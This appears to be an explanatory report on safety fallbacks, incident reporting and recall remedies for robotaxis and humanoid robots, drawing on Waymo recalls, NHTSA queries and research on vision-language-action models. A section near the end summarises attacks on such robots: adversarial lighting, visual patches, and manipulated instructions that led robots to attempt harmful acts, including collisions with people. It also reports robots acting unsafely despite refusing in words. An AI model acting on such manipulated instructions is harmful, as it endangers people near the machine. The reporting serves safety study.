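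In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study a related problem. An action can pass the safety check but leave the vision-language-action model (VLA) with no way to finish its task safely, even if another controller could. They tested VLAs on finding, picking up or fetching objects in simulated homes. One comparison method ranked each VLA's candidate actions by the VLA's own preference and by the safety margin of the next step alone. Across six settings, it reduced the simulator's penalty for unsafe events by 36% to 88%, but the success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Some of the reduction in the penalty probably came from robots giving up early. In one setting, the average run shrank from 134 steps to 96, which left less time for collisions.

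The team's own method, VICS-G, steps in only at certain warning signs, such as the robot repeating a move that has just failed. It then estimates whether the VLA can still finish the task safely. Success stayed within 2.5 points of the unfiltered VLA's, but the penalty fell by only between 1.9% and 57.5%. VICS-G also can't rescue a robot from a trap that shows no warning sign.

Simulating the future directly is more thorough but takes more computation. In a further test, the program could pause once per run, compare up to three actions and simulate four continuations of each. The number of runs that succeeded without any penalty rose from 48 out of 172 (27.9%) to 52 (30.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

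### When stopping causes the harm

On the road, the fallback is supposed to end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low when the trip can't continue. A Level 4 car has to reach this state without a driver's help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven US developers by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that companies typically describe it as pulling off to the side of the road. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that pulls safely off the freeway when its remote specialist doesn't answer.

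Stopping in the lane is quicker than pulling over but leaves the vehicle in traffic, while pulling over means driving on after something has gone wrong. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. As Koopman and Widen recount, the robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath and doing more harm than if it had stayed where it was.

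Cruise tried to portray the accident as an unforeseeable freak event, but Koopman and Widen object that a vehicle shouldn't move after hitting someone until it has established where that person is. The rule is sensible, but the car has to recognise that it has hit a person, and its sensors may not show what is underneath it. The manoeuvre also relied on the perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian, whereas a Simplex fallback is designed not to depend on the untrusted part. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of February 2026 that its cars pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. That is dangerous unless the car first makes sure that nobody is trapped.

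### Eight hundred cars with the same fallback

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. When a car is unsure, it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

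Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the surge began at about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and over 96% of the 1,593 ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had to move two. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that at a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

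This can happen so quickly because each assistant serves many cars, and requests queue when too many cars need help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose each request takes an assistant 20 seconds. If any of the 70 can take any request, together they clear 210 a minute, and at 200 a minute there is hardly any wait. At 250 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes almost three minutes to reach an assistant.

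Waiting for confirmation reduces the risk of a crash at a single junction, and Waymo says it introduced the practice out of caution when it had few cars. But the risk of waiting depends on how many other cars are doing the same. Some of the robotaxis blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

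Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. A time limit on each request could have made them do the same when answers were late, although a car at the front of a queue may have no free kerb within reach. Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross junctions with unlit traffic lights with fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. This should prevent a repeat of the jam, but it removes a human check from some crossings where the car is unsure.

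The fix is also specific to power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, which might cut off power, the phone network and some streets at once. California has since tightened its rules. Operators have to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), respond promptly when officials order vehicles out of an area. They also have to report immobilised vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These rules help the city deal with stopped cars but do not prevent a fleet from freezing.

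### Robots that fall when they stop

Factory robots have an emergency stop that cuts the power to their motors. A welding arm then brakes and holds still, but a robot on two legs falls over. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). A safety engineer quoted in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". The makers say they know of no serious injuries.

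If a machine of height L tips over like a rigid, uniform pole, its top hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.8 metres, this is about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h. The falling machine could hit anyone within 1.8 metres.

A humanoid in mid-stride may need another step or two before it can stand still. Its fallback is therefore a balance controller that has to keep working after something else has failed. Such a controller is very different from the simple, trusted one in Simplex, especially if the robot learned to balance by training.

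No published international safety standard specifically addresses this problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need power to stay upright. It covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled machines, because experts could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the project won approval in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aims to publish in about May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, calls this a fast schedule for a standard.

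Makers have come up with their own solutions in the meantime:

- Neura Robotics says its 176-pound 4NE1 first tries to regain its balance when it detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.
- Dexmate puts its robots' long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics, so that the centre of mass stays low.
- Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas enclosure at a car-parts factory.

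The enclosure and the wheels are easier to assure because they don't require the robot to do anything at the moment of failure. But they rule out some of what makes humanoids attractive, such as climbing stairs or working next to people. A controlled collapse keeps those advantages and makes the danger zone much smaller, but it won't protect a child holding the robot's leg, and if it depends on powered joints, it won't work when the battery fails.

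### A person as the fallback

The Waymo cars in San Francisco waited too long for people to answer, but in Austin, Texas, a person gave the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account of the Austin case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

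At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that federal regulators were still examining a series of school bus violations, including this one, in November.

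The car was right to stop, but the fallback led it to drive on. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this case casts doubt on that claim. A car may well reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, because it can check the path with its own sensors. But it requests help with whether a bus's signals are on because its own reading is uncertain, so it has little basis for overriding the reply.

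The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but neither seems likely. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus was displaying its signals both when the car stopped and when it drove past. An agent in Michigan would normally hold a US licence, since Waymo requires all its agents to be licensed.

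The agent's view, workload and haste remain possible explanations, because the NTSB's preliminary findings don't establish which images the agent saw, how many requests the agent had just handled or how many seconds the answer took. The job itself makes this kind of mistake plausible. Waymo's agents receive a question about a scene they have never seen, answer it within seconds and move on to another car. The company scores them on handling time as well as correctness. Four other cars driving past the bus could also have made the road look open, though there is no evidence that this influenced the agent.

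More is known about how Waymo selects and trains its remote assistants than about how often they are right. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company describes four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the agents in each country. Agents have to pass a test for each type of request, practise on recordings of real events and retrain every six months. Agents who make a mistake lose their certification until they have had further training. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it follows the industry's best practice, but this does not establish an error rate. California requires remote assistants to have training and a driving licence. Sidley notes that the state dropped a plan to require a permit as well, and now requires one only for people who drive cars remotely.

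To assess the risk, an outsider would need at least

harmful answers per million miles = requests per million miles × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the car acts on.

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars ask remote agents for help. Waymo argues that this number is not very informative because the cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies. Waymo could measure the share of wrong answers with the recordings it already uses for training. If agents gave no wrong answers on 3,000 recorded school buses with active signals, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 1,000. The agents would have to see these recordings mixed in with ordinary requests and at the usual pace. Otherwise, the test would measure how they perform when they know that a school bus is coming.

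The car could also require a second agent to confirm every "no". A wrong "no" sent the Waymo past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus left. The second agent would catch many mistakes, provided that the two didn't make the same one, but the extra requests would lengthen the queue in a surge like the one in San Francisco.

### The missing proof

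None of these machines has a fallback that has been proved safe in every state where the machine may use it. Engineers can prove this for a car braking for a stationary obstacle on a dry road, as long as the alarm comes before the gap shrinks to the stopping distance. Nobody has proved it for a robotaxi in city traffic or a humanoid robot walking among people.

One difficulty is that alarms often go off because perception has become unreliable. The machine then doesn't know which state it is in, so the fallback has to be safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. Another difficulty is that R depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a robotaxi parked in front of a fire station is safe only until a fire engine has to leave.

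Developers can make C smaller by having a car drive more slowly or avoid roads without a shoulder, or by putting a robot on wheels, but each of these makes the machine less useful. They can also provide several fallbacks so that every state has at least one safe option, but the machine then has to choose the right one. Cruise's robotaxi could have stayed where it was, but it pulled over because it had lost track of the person underneath.

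## Learning from incidents and checking that fixes work

A good fallback limits the harm when a controller fails, but the developer still has to stop the failure from happening again. Someone must notice and report it. Engineers then find the cause, change the system, usually with a software update, and check that the fix worked. Ideally, other developers hear about the problem before their own machines have it.

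Waymo's recalls show how well these steps work, because US law requires the company to describe each one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall doesn't require a garage visit. The company has twice finished the update before filing the recall.

| Recall | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
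|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, complete on 17 November 2025 | More incidents, and a federal query in November 2026 |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, complete on 29 June 2026 | 11 more incidents by 9 November |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet, so no freeway trips | Too early to tell |
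| 26E087, November 2026 | Driving on after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | Software, complete on 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

### Noticing a failure that hurts nobody

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In its account of the recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes this as the first known case and says its own field monitoring found it.

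NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report, which showed a Waymo in Atlanta, also on 22 September, driving around the front of a bus and past children who were getting off. It opened an investigation on 17 October. The case file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists that one incident and none reported by the manufacturer. Since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the investigators thought it very likely that there had been others.

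School buses in Austin carry cameras that record cars passing an extended stop arm. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the school district had documented by late November. Education Week (2026) puts the district's count at 23 by late January. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. A district whose buses had no cameras might have recorded none, so these counts depend partly on how closely people were watching.

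The car's monitors are unlikely to detect such a failure, because nothing about the drive looks abnormal. Waymo found the cause only when its engineers examined why cars were passing school buses more often.

### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a serious crash, up from one, and lets them report minor ones monthly. The order works reasonably well for the events it covers. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

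But the order applies only to crashes, so it doesn't cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA had to request information about those incidents separately. In its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how the company learned of each incident, what caused it, what part remote assistance played and what tests Waymo had run. It also asked how many times each car had ever encountered a stopped school bus, which nobody can work out from crash reports.

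California goes further. It has long required companies testing automated cars to report collisions, and it now requires them to report immobilised vehicles too. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 28 April 2026 also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict part of a fleet's operations. A citation can record a dangerous manoeuvre even if there was no collision, but only if an officer sees it or a camera captures it.

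Robots off the road have no equivalent of the Standing General Order. In US workplaces, the employer must report a death to the safety regulator, OSHA, within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24. This rule applies whether a learned controller or a fixed program controlled the robot, and it doesn't cover near misses. For a robot in the home, the manufacturer must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If a humanoid drops a kettle beside a toddler, the manufacturer has to judge whether the robot had such a defect or just made one of its normal errors. Neither rule requires anyone to report how many hours the robots have operated.

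Private registers fill part of the gap. One of them, The Machine Record, covers commercial physical robots of all kinds and links each case to its sources. Its entry on the school buses, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, shows the limits of working from outside. The entry relies on three press reports, and its "date of incident" is the day NHTSA opened the query. A register like this helps people find cases, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

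### Finding the cause

In an unusually specific diagnosis, Waymo traced the school bus failures to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Both functions are sensible on their own, but combining them created the danger, which is the kind of emergent behaviour between modules that Zheng and colleagues warn about.

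This cause was probably easier to find because the behaviour appeared with a particular release, which engineers could compare with the one before. It probably also helped that the system produces intermediate results people can interpret, such as a prediction of where the bus is about to go. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter in simulation and correct one of these results at a time. If the car stays put once the prediction is corrected, the error was in the prediction.

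That method doesn't work on a single network that turns images directly into actions. A robot running a vision-language-action model (VLA) has billions of parameters between its camera and its motors, and none of them stands for "the bus is about to leave". NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. The maker of a VLA robot could supply the planned path but might have no predictions to show. Comparing versions also helps less after retraining, because training can change nearly every parameter. Engineers could retrain without some of the new data to see if the fault disappears, but that is expensive, and the cause may be spread over thousands of examples that each look harmless.

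The diagnosis in the freeway recall is less complete. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its cars entered construction zones by wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are a planning error and a perception error, which need different repairs. Waymo may know which cars made which error, but outsiders can't tell from the filing.

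The last recall in the table began with a crash on 8 May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The crash seems to have happened because the car did not remember the signal. Engineers fixing this also have to specify when the instruction expires, because a car that never forgot it would keep waiting after the officer had left.

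In both the school bus cases and this crash, a car stopped correctly and then started again too early. Anyone who files the bus cases under "school buses" and the crash under "traffic police" could miss this connection. The connection is a reason to test other situations in which a car has to stay stopped although the way ahead looks clear, such as a level crossing where a second train is coming.

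### Repairs that damage something else

A programmer who adds a rule about school buses changes what the car does near school buses. Retraining a network on school buses can change what it does anywhere, because the same parameters are at work in every situation. Let θ stand for the parameters, L_A for the network's error on the case under repair and L_B for its error on some other case. One small training step of size η moves the parameters to

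θ′ = θ − η∇L_A,

where the gradient ∇L_A lists how quickly the error rises with each parameter. The effect on the other case is approximately

change in L_B ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

A gradient update that repairs a controller's error in one case also reduces its error in another if both errors fall when the parameters move in similar directions, which makes the inner product of their gradients positive. If the product is negative, the update makes the other case worse. In a network with billions of parameters and countless other cases, some of these products are almost certain to be negative.

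Developers limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training data. They also run regression tests, which check that each new version still handles a set of situations that earlier versions handled correctly. These tests can't detect damage outside that set. Waymo's August release presumably passed the company's tests, but it still made the cars worse around school buses. A network trained on every recorded failure may also learn those recordings without learning the general lesson, so it is better to keep some of them back for testing.

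Even a remedy that targets the right problem can have side effects. Waymo's cars no longer prioritize clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus, which could leave a fire engine stuck behind a stopped car. They also now slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which is dangerous if all they have detected is a stray cone in fast traffic.

Restricting where the machine operates avoids retraining. NHTSA reports that after the flood in San Antonio, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and that every affected car had the change by 20 April 2026. Verifying that a car has stayed off the freeway is much easier than verifying that it will recognise a closed lane. But a weather limit works only if someone knows about the weather in time, and passengers lose the service. Waymo had yet to describe the permanent remedy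 to NHTSA.

### Did the school bus remedy work?

Waymo decided on an urgent software update on 30 October 2025 and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The public document withholds the total number of incidents as confidential.

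The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the remedy does not prove that it failed, because the majority could be 51% or 95%, and the fleet drove far more miles in that period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time. There were about 36 school weeks between then and the query, during which the cars would have driven about 140 million miles at the early 2026 pace of 17 million miles a month. If the remedy had changed nothing and incidents had been proportional to mileage, nearly 90% of them would have come afterwards. The rate per mile fell by about four-fifths if 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, but more than doubled if 95% did.

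These figures are rough because miles are only a proxy for encounters with school buses, and Waymo was expanding into new cities where school buses may be more or less common. Reporting probably improved once the story was in the news, which would make the later period look worse than it was. The count shows that the behaviour continued, but not whether it became rarer.

According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations supports its claim of improvement. The company knew of 12 citations related to the defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received roughly 34 citations in the 20 or so school weeks between the start of April and the query. If violations had continued at the old rate, police and school cameras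 would probably not have missed them all, unless monitoring had stopped.

The improvement may have come from later changes, though. Five of Austin's first 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but Austin's cameras recorded more violations after the December recall. At least one of these, on 12 January, involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant, which the November update was not meant to address. Even if that update completely fixed the problem it targeted, cars could still have driven past school buses. NHTSA plans to investigate what caused the later incidents, and engineers should learn more from those causes than from the total number of incidents.

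EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo said it would answer the agency's questions and would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. That request is reasonable, because recalls were developed for defective parts, where a garage can count how many cars have received the new part. On 17 November, 100% of the affected cars had the new software, but that figure doesn't show how they behaved near a bus.

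### Closed freeway lanes

The evidence against the freeway remedy is stronger. One Waymo car on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger said his car sped up among the warning signs while police chased it.

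Waymo pulled its cars off the freeways and prepared a software update meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car under uncertainty. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. Freedom Bunker dates the return to 29 July, in Phoenix, perhaps because it counts only rides with passengers.

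AutoSpies reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo had already imposed further restrictions by then. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found a continuing hazard despite those restrictions and other corrective actions, and banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Besides the construction zones, the DMV pointed to a car that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on 6 November. Officers had to block it with their cruisers.

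Waymo stopped freeway trips in other states too, and on 19 November it filed the two latest recalls. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company calling them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls cover 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet.

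As with the school buses, outsiders can't tell whether the rate of incidents fell, because Waymo doesn't publish how many closures its cars pass safely. Waymo points out that none of the 11 recent incidents caused a collision or an injury. But with so few incidents, the chance of an injury in each one could still be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence), and people may be working on foot behind the cones. The DMV was right to act without waiting for a rate, because the remedy was supposed to keep cars out of construction zones and they were still driving into them.

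*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". That wording doesn't specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly first.

### How much evidence a remedy needs

Suppose a car failed in one of every 2,000 encounters with a stopped school bus before a fix. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 encounters without a failure to show an improvement at 95% confidence. If one failure occurs during the test, it would take about 9,500 encounters. Showing that the new failure rate is at most a tenth of the old one would take 60,000 encounters without a failure.

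A remedy that works can easily fail this test. If it halves the failure rate, the chance of 6,000 encounters without a failure is only 22%. If it cuts the rate to a tenth, the chance is 74%. A developer who treats one new failure as proof that the remedy did nothing will therefore often be wrong.

The old rate is also an estimate. Say it came from 10 failures in 20,000 encounters, and the updated cars then complete m encounters without one. If the remedy had made no difference, the chance that all 10 failures would fall in the earlier period is

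(20,000/(20,000 + m))¹⁰,

which drops to 5% when m is about 7,000. If the same rate came from just three failures in 6,000 encounters, m would have to be about 10,300. Developers usually want to fix a dangerous behaviour after very few failures, and that is exactly when the old rate is least certain.

These numbers are attainable for school buses. If each of 3,000 cars meets two stopped buses in a school week, the fleet has 6,000 encounters. The cars would have to record every encounter, and someone would have to check a sample for missed buses, since a car wouldn't count a bus it never recognised. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters. Publishing it with the number of failures before and after each update would largely settle the argument over the remedy.

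Fixes for freeway closures are much harder to test. The 13 incidents before the June recall happened on only three dates, with seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software that meet the same row of cones are likely to make the same mistake, so those seven are closer to one failure than to seven. A test should therefore count separate closures rather than cars. If the fleet passed ten different closures a night, 6,000 would take 600 nights, and Waymo would have changed its software many times by then. The gap before October also shows that a quiet period proves little, since Waymo's cars had no such incident in July, August or September if its count is complete.

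There are quicker ways to gather some of the evidence:

- Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same recorded encounters. If the old version fails in 50 and the new one in none, the remedy clearly helps in those situations. The simulator has to respond realistically once the new version does something different, though.
- A car with a human driver can approach real closures while the driver prevents any harm. The California ban applies to cars without a driver, so Waymo can still do this there. The test has to count each time the driver steps in when the car would otherwise have gone through the cones.
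- A developer can install an update on randomly chosen cars first and compare them with the others over the same days. This removes differences in the season, the school calendar and the amount of publicity.

The last method is the fairest comparison, but it leaves some cars with a known defect for longer. Waymo's school bus update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, so Waymo could have randomised the order without adding delay. A comparison that short would probably have included too few failures to settle the question, but it would have avoided the problems that make the NHTSA count hard to interpret.

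### Near misses and shared lessons

The aviation industry learned from a crash why airlines should share near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

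The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes in confidence. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before publication. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines also pool data from flight recorders, which can reveal risky landing approaches that no pilot thought worth reporting.

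Much of this would carry over to robots. Remote assistants, test drivers, warehouse workers and engineers all see near misses, and the machines record far more than a cockpit does. Findings about causes would transfer less well, because two companies' networks can fail in the same situation for unrelated reasons. But the situation itself is useful to every developer. For example, any of them could use the scene in which passing traffic hides a police officer without knowing how Waymo's software works.

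Companies have good reasons to keep such scenes to themselves. Collecting rare failures takes a great deal of driving, and the collection gives a company an advantage over its competitors. An injured person's lawyer could use a frank account of a near miss to show that the company knew of the danger. Openness can also make a company look worse than its rivals. Waymo's filing on school buses explains the defect better than most recall reports do, and journalists quoted it against the company. Tesla removes the descriptions from its crash reports, which gives critics less to quote.

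The confidentiality robotaxi companies have today does little to help others learn. In aviation, NASA publishes what happened without identifying those involved, whereas NHTSA's school bus query names the company but withholds the number of incidents. Under a scheme modelled on aviation's, a neutral body could collect reports of near misses, remove the company's name and publish each one as a scenario for simulation. Anonymity would be hard to maintain while so few companies run driverless cars, since a near miss in a city with one operator identifies that operator. Protection from penalties is also harder to justify for a company that profits from the service than for a pilot who risks a licence by admitting a mistake. Limiting the protection to events without injuries, much as aviation excludes accidents, would partly answer that objection.

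## Where safety, security and machine learning requirements conflict

Sharing near misses would help every developer of driverless cars, but a public collection of scenes in which robotaxis fail would also help anyone who wanted to make one fail. This conflict arises because safety and security treat risk differently. Safety engineers estimate the residual risk as an average, E[f(x)], over scenarios x that occur with their usual frequencies. An attacker picks the most damaging option from the set A of things within their power:

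risk under attack = max over a in A of E[f(x, a)].

Here f(x, a) is 1 if the machine fails in scenario x when the attacker does a, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rare pattern of shadows makes a robotaxi brake dangerously on one trip in ten million. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week has this failure about once every 20 weeks. An attacker who can reproduce the pattern at a junction that 200 of the cars cross each day could cause 200 failures a day, because all the cars run the same software. The miles the fleet has already driven can't be used to put an upper limit on this risk. A proof that covers every input in a stated set still holds if the attacker can't produce an input outside that set.

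### What attacks on robots have achieved

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on three sets of simulated tasks. It succeeded in 58% to 89% of attempts under normal light and in none under lighting chosen to disrupt it. Randomly chosen lighting reduced success to between 8% and 22%, so much of this weakness would matter even if nobody attacked the robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a visual disturbance cut a physical robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

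Attackers can also manipulate the instructions. Perlo and colleagues review experiments in which commercial robots inherited the weaknesses of the language models that run them. Manipulated instructions led the robots to attempt harmful tasks that they should have refused, including deliberate collisions with people. Even when a model refuses a request in words, it can still output unsafe actions, as *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) highlights.

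Liu and colleagues' survey covers 58 attacks and 61 defences published up to August 2026. Most of the attacks target perception or the interface through which a model issues actions. Researchers have paid much less attention to robots' long-term memory, their networks and the messages they send each other. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers reflects researchers' interest rather than the danger. The experiments show that an attack is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often one will happen.

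### A machine that anyone can stop

The attacks that robotaxi passengers have experienced need no technical skill. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a ride in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and threatened to kill its three passengers. The car stayed where it was because he was standing next to it. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while somebody was that close. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

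Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a Wired report in which police and company officials describe a man who hunted for the cars, trapped them and threw eggs at them. Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence", and it probably is, but its frequency depends on how many people want to trap the cars, and one person can do it repeatedly.

A stationary car is usually the minimal risk condition, but here it kept the passengers within reach of their attacker. A human driver would have driven off. To do the same, a robotaxi would have to distinguish an attacker from an ordinary pedestrian. Suppose one in 100,000 people who stand close to a car is attacking it, and the car misclassifies 0.1% of the others as attackers. It would then drive off next to about 100 innocent people for every attacker it escaped. At those rates, it is better for the car to stay stopped.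 It could reverse when the road behind is clear, but two people could block it at both ends.

### Access for emergency crews

Firefighters need to move an obstructing car within seconds, but a car that anybody can move is easy to steal and can endanger its passengers. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* reports that in July 2026 the federal regulator NHTSA wrote to robotaxi companies that their cars had repeatedly blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes. NHTSA called this unacceptable and said that such scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases".

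Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so responders have to move it with the touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* reports an Austin fire captain's doubts that the screen will work with thick gloves, cracked glass or no power. If it doesn't, responders have to call Tesla. They must be in uniform and ready to show a badge to a camera on the car before a person will help them. No one has yet reported a Cybercab obstructing an emergency, so it is unknown how long this takes in practice.

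The check takes time and may not add much security, since an employee looking at a camera image may not recognise a fake badge. A better compromise might be to make the check depend on how much control it grants. Any member of a fire crew could use a simple physical control to move an empty car a few metres at walking pace, but would have to authenticate to drive it away or unlock it with passengers inside. Even the simple control could be abused, because a few metres is enough to move a car onto a railway crossing.

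### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

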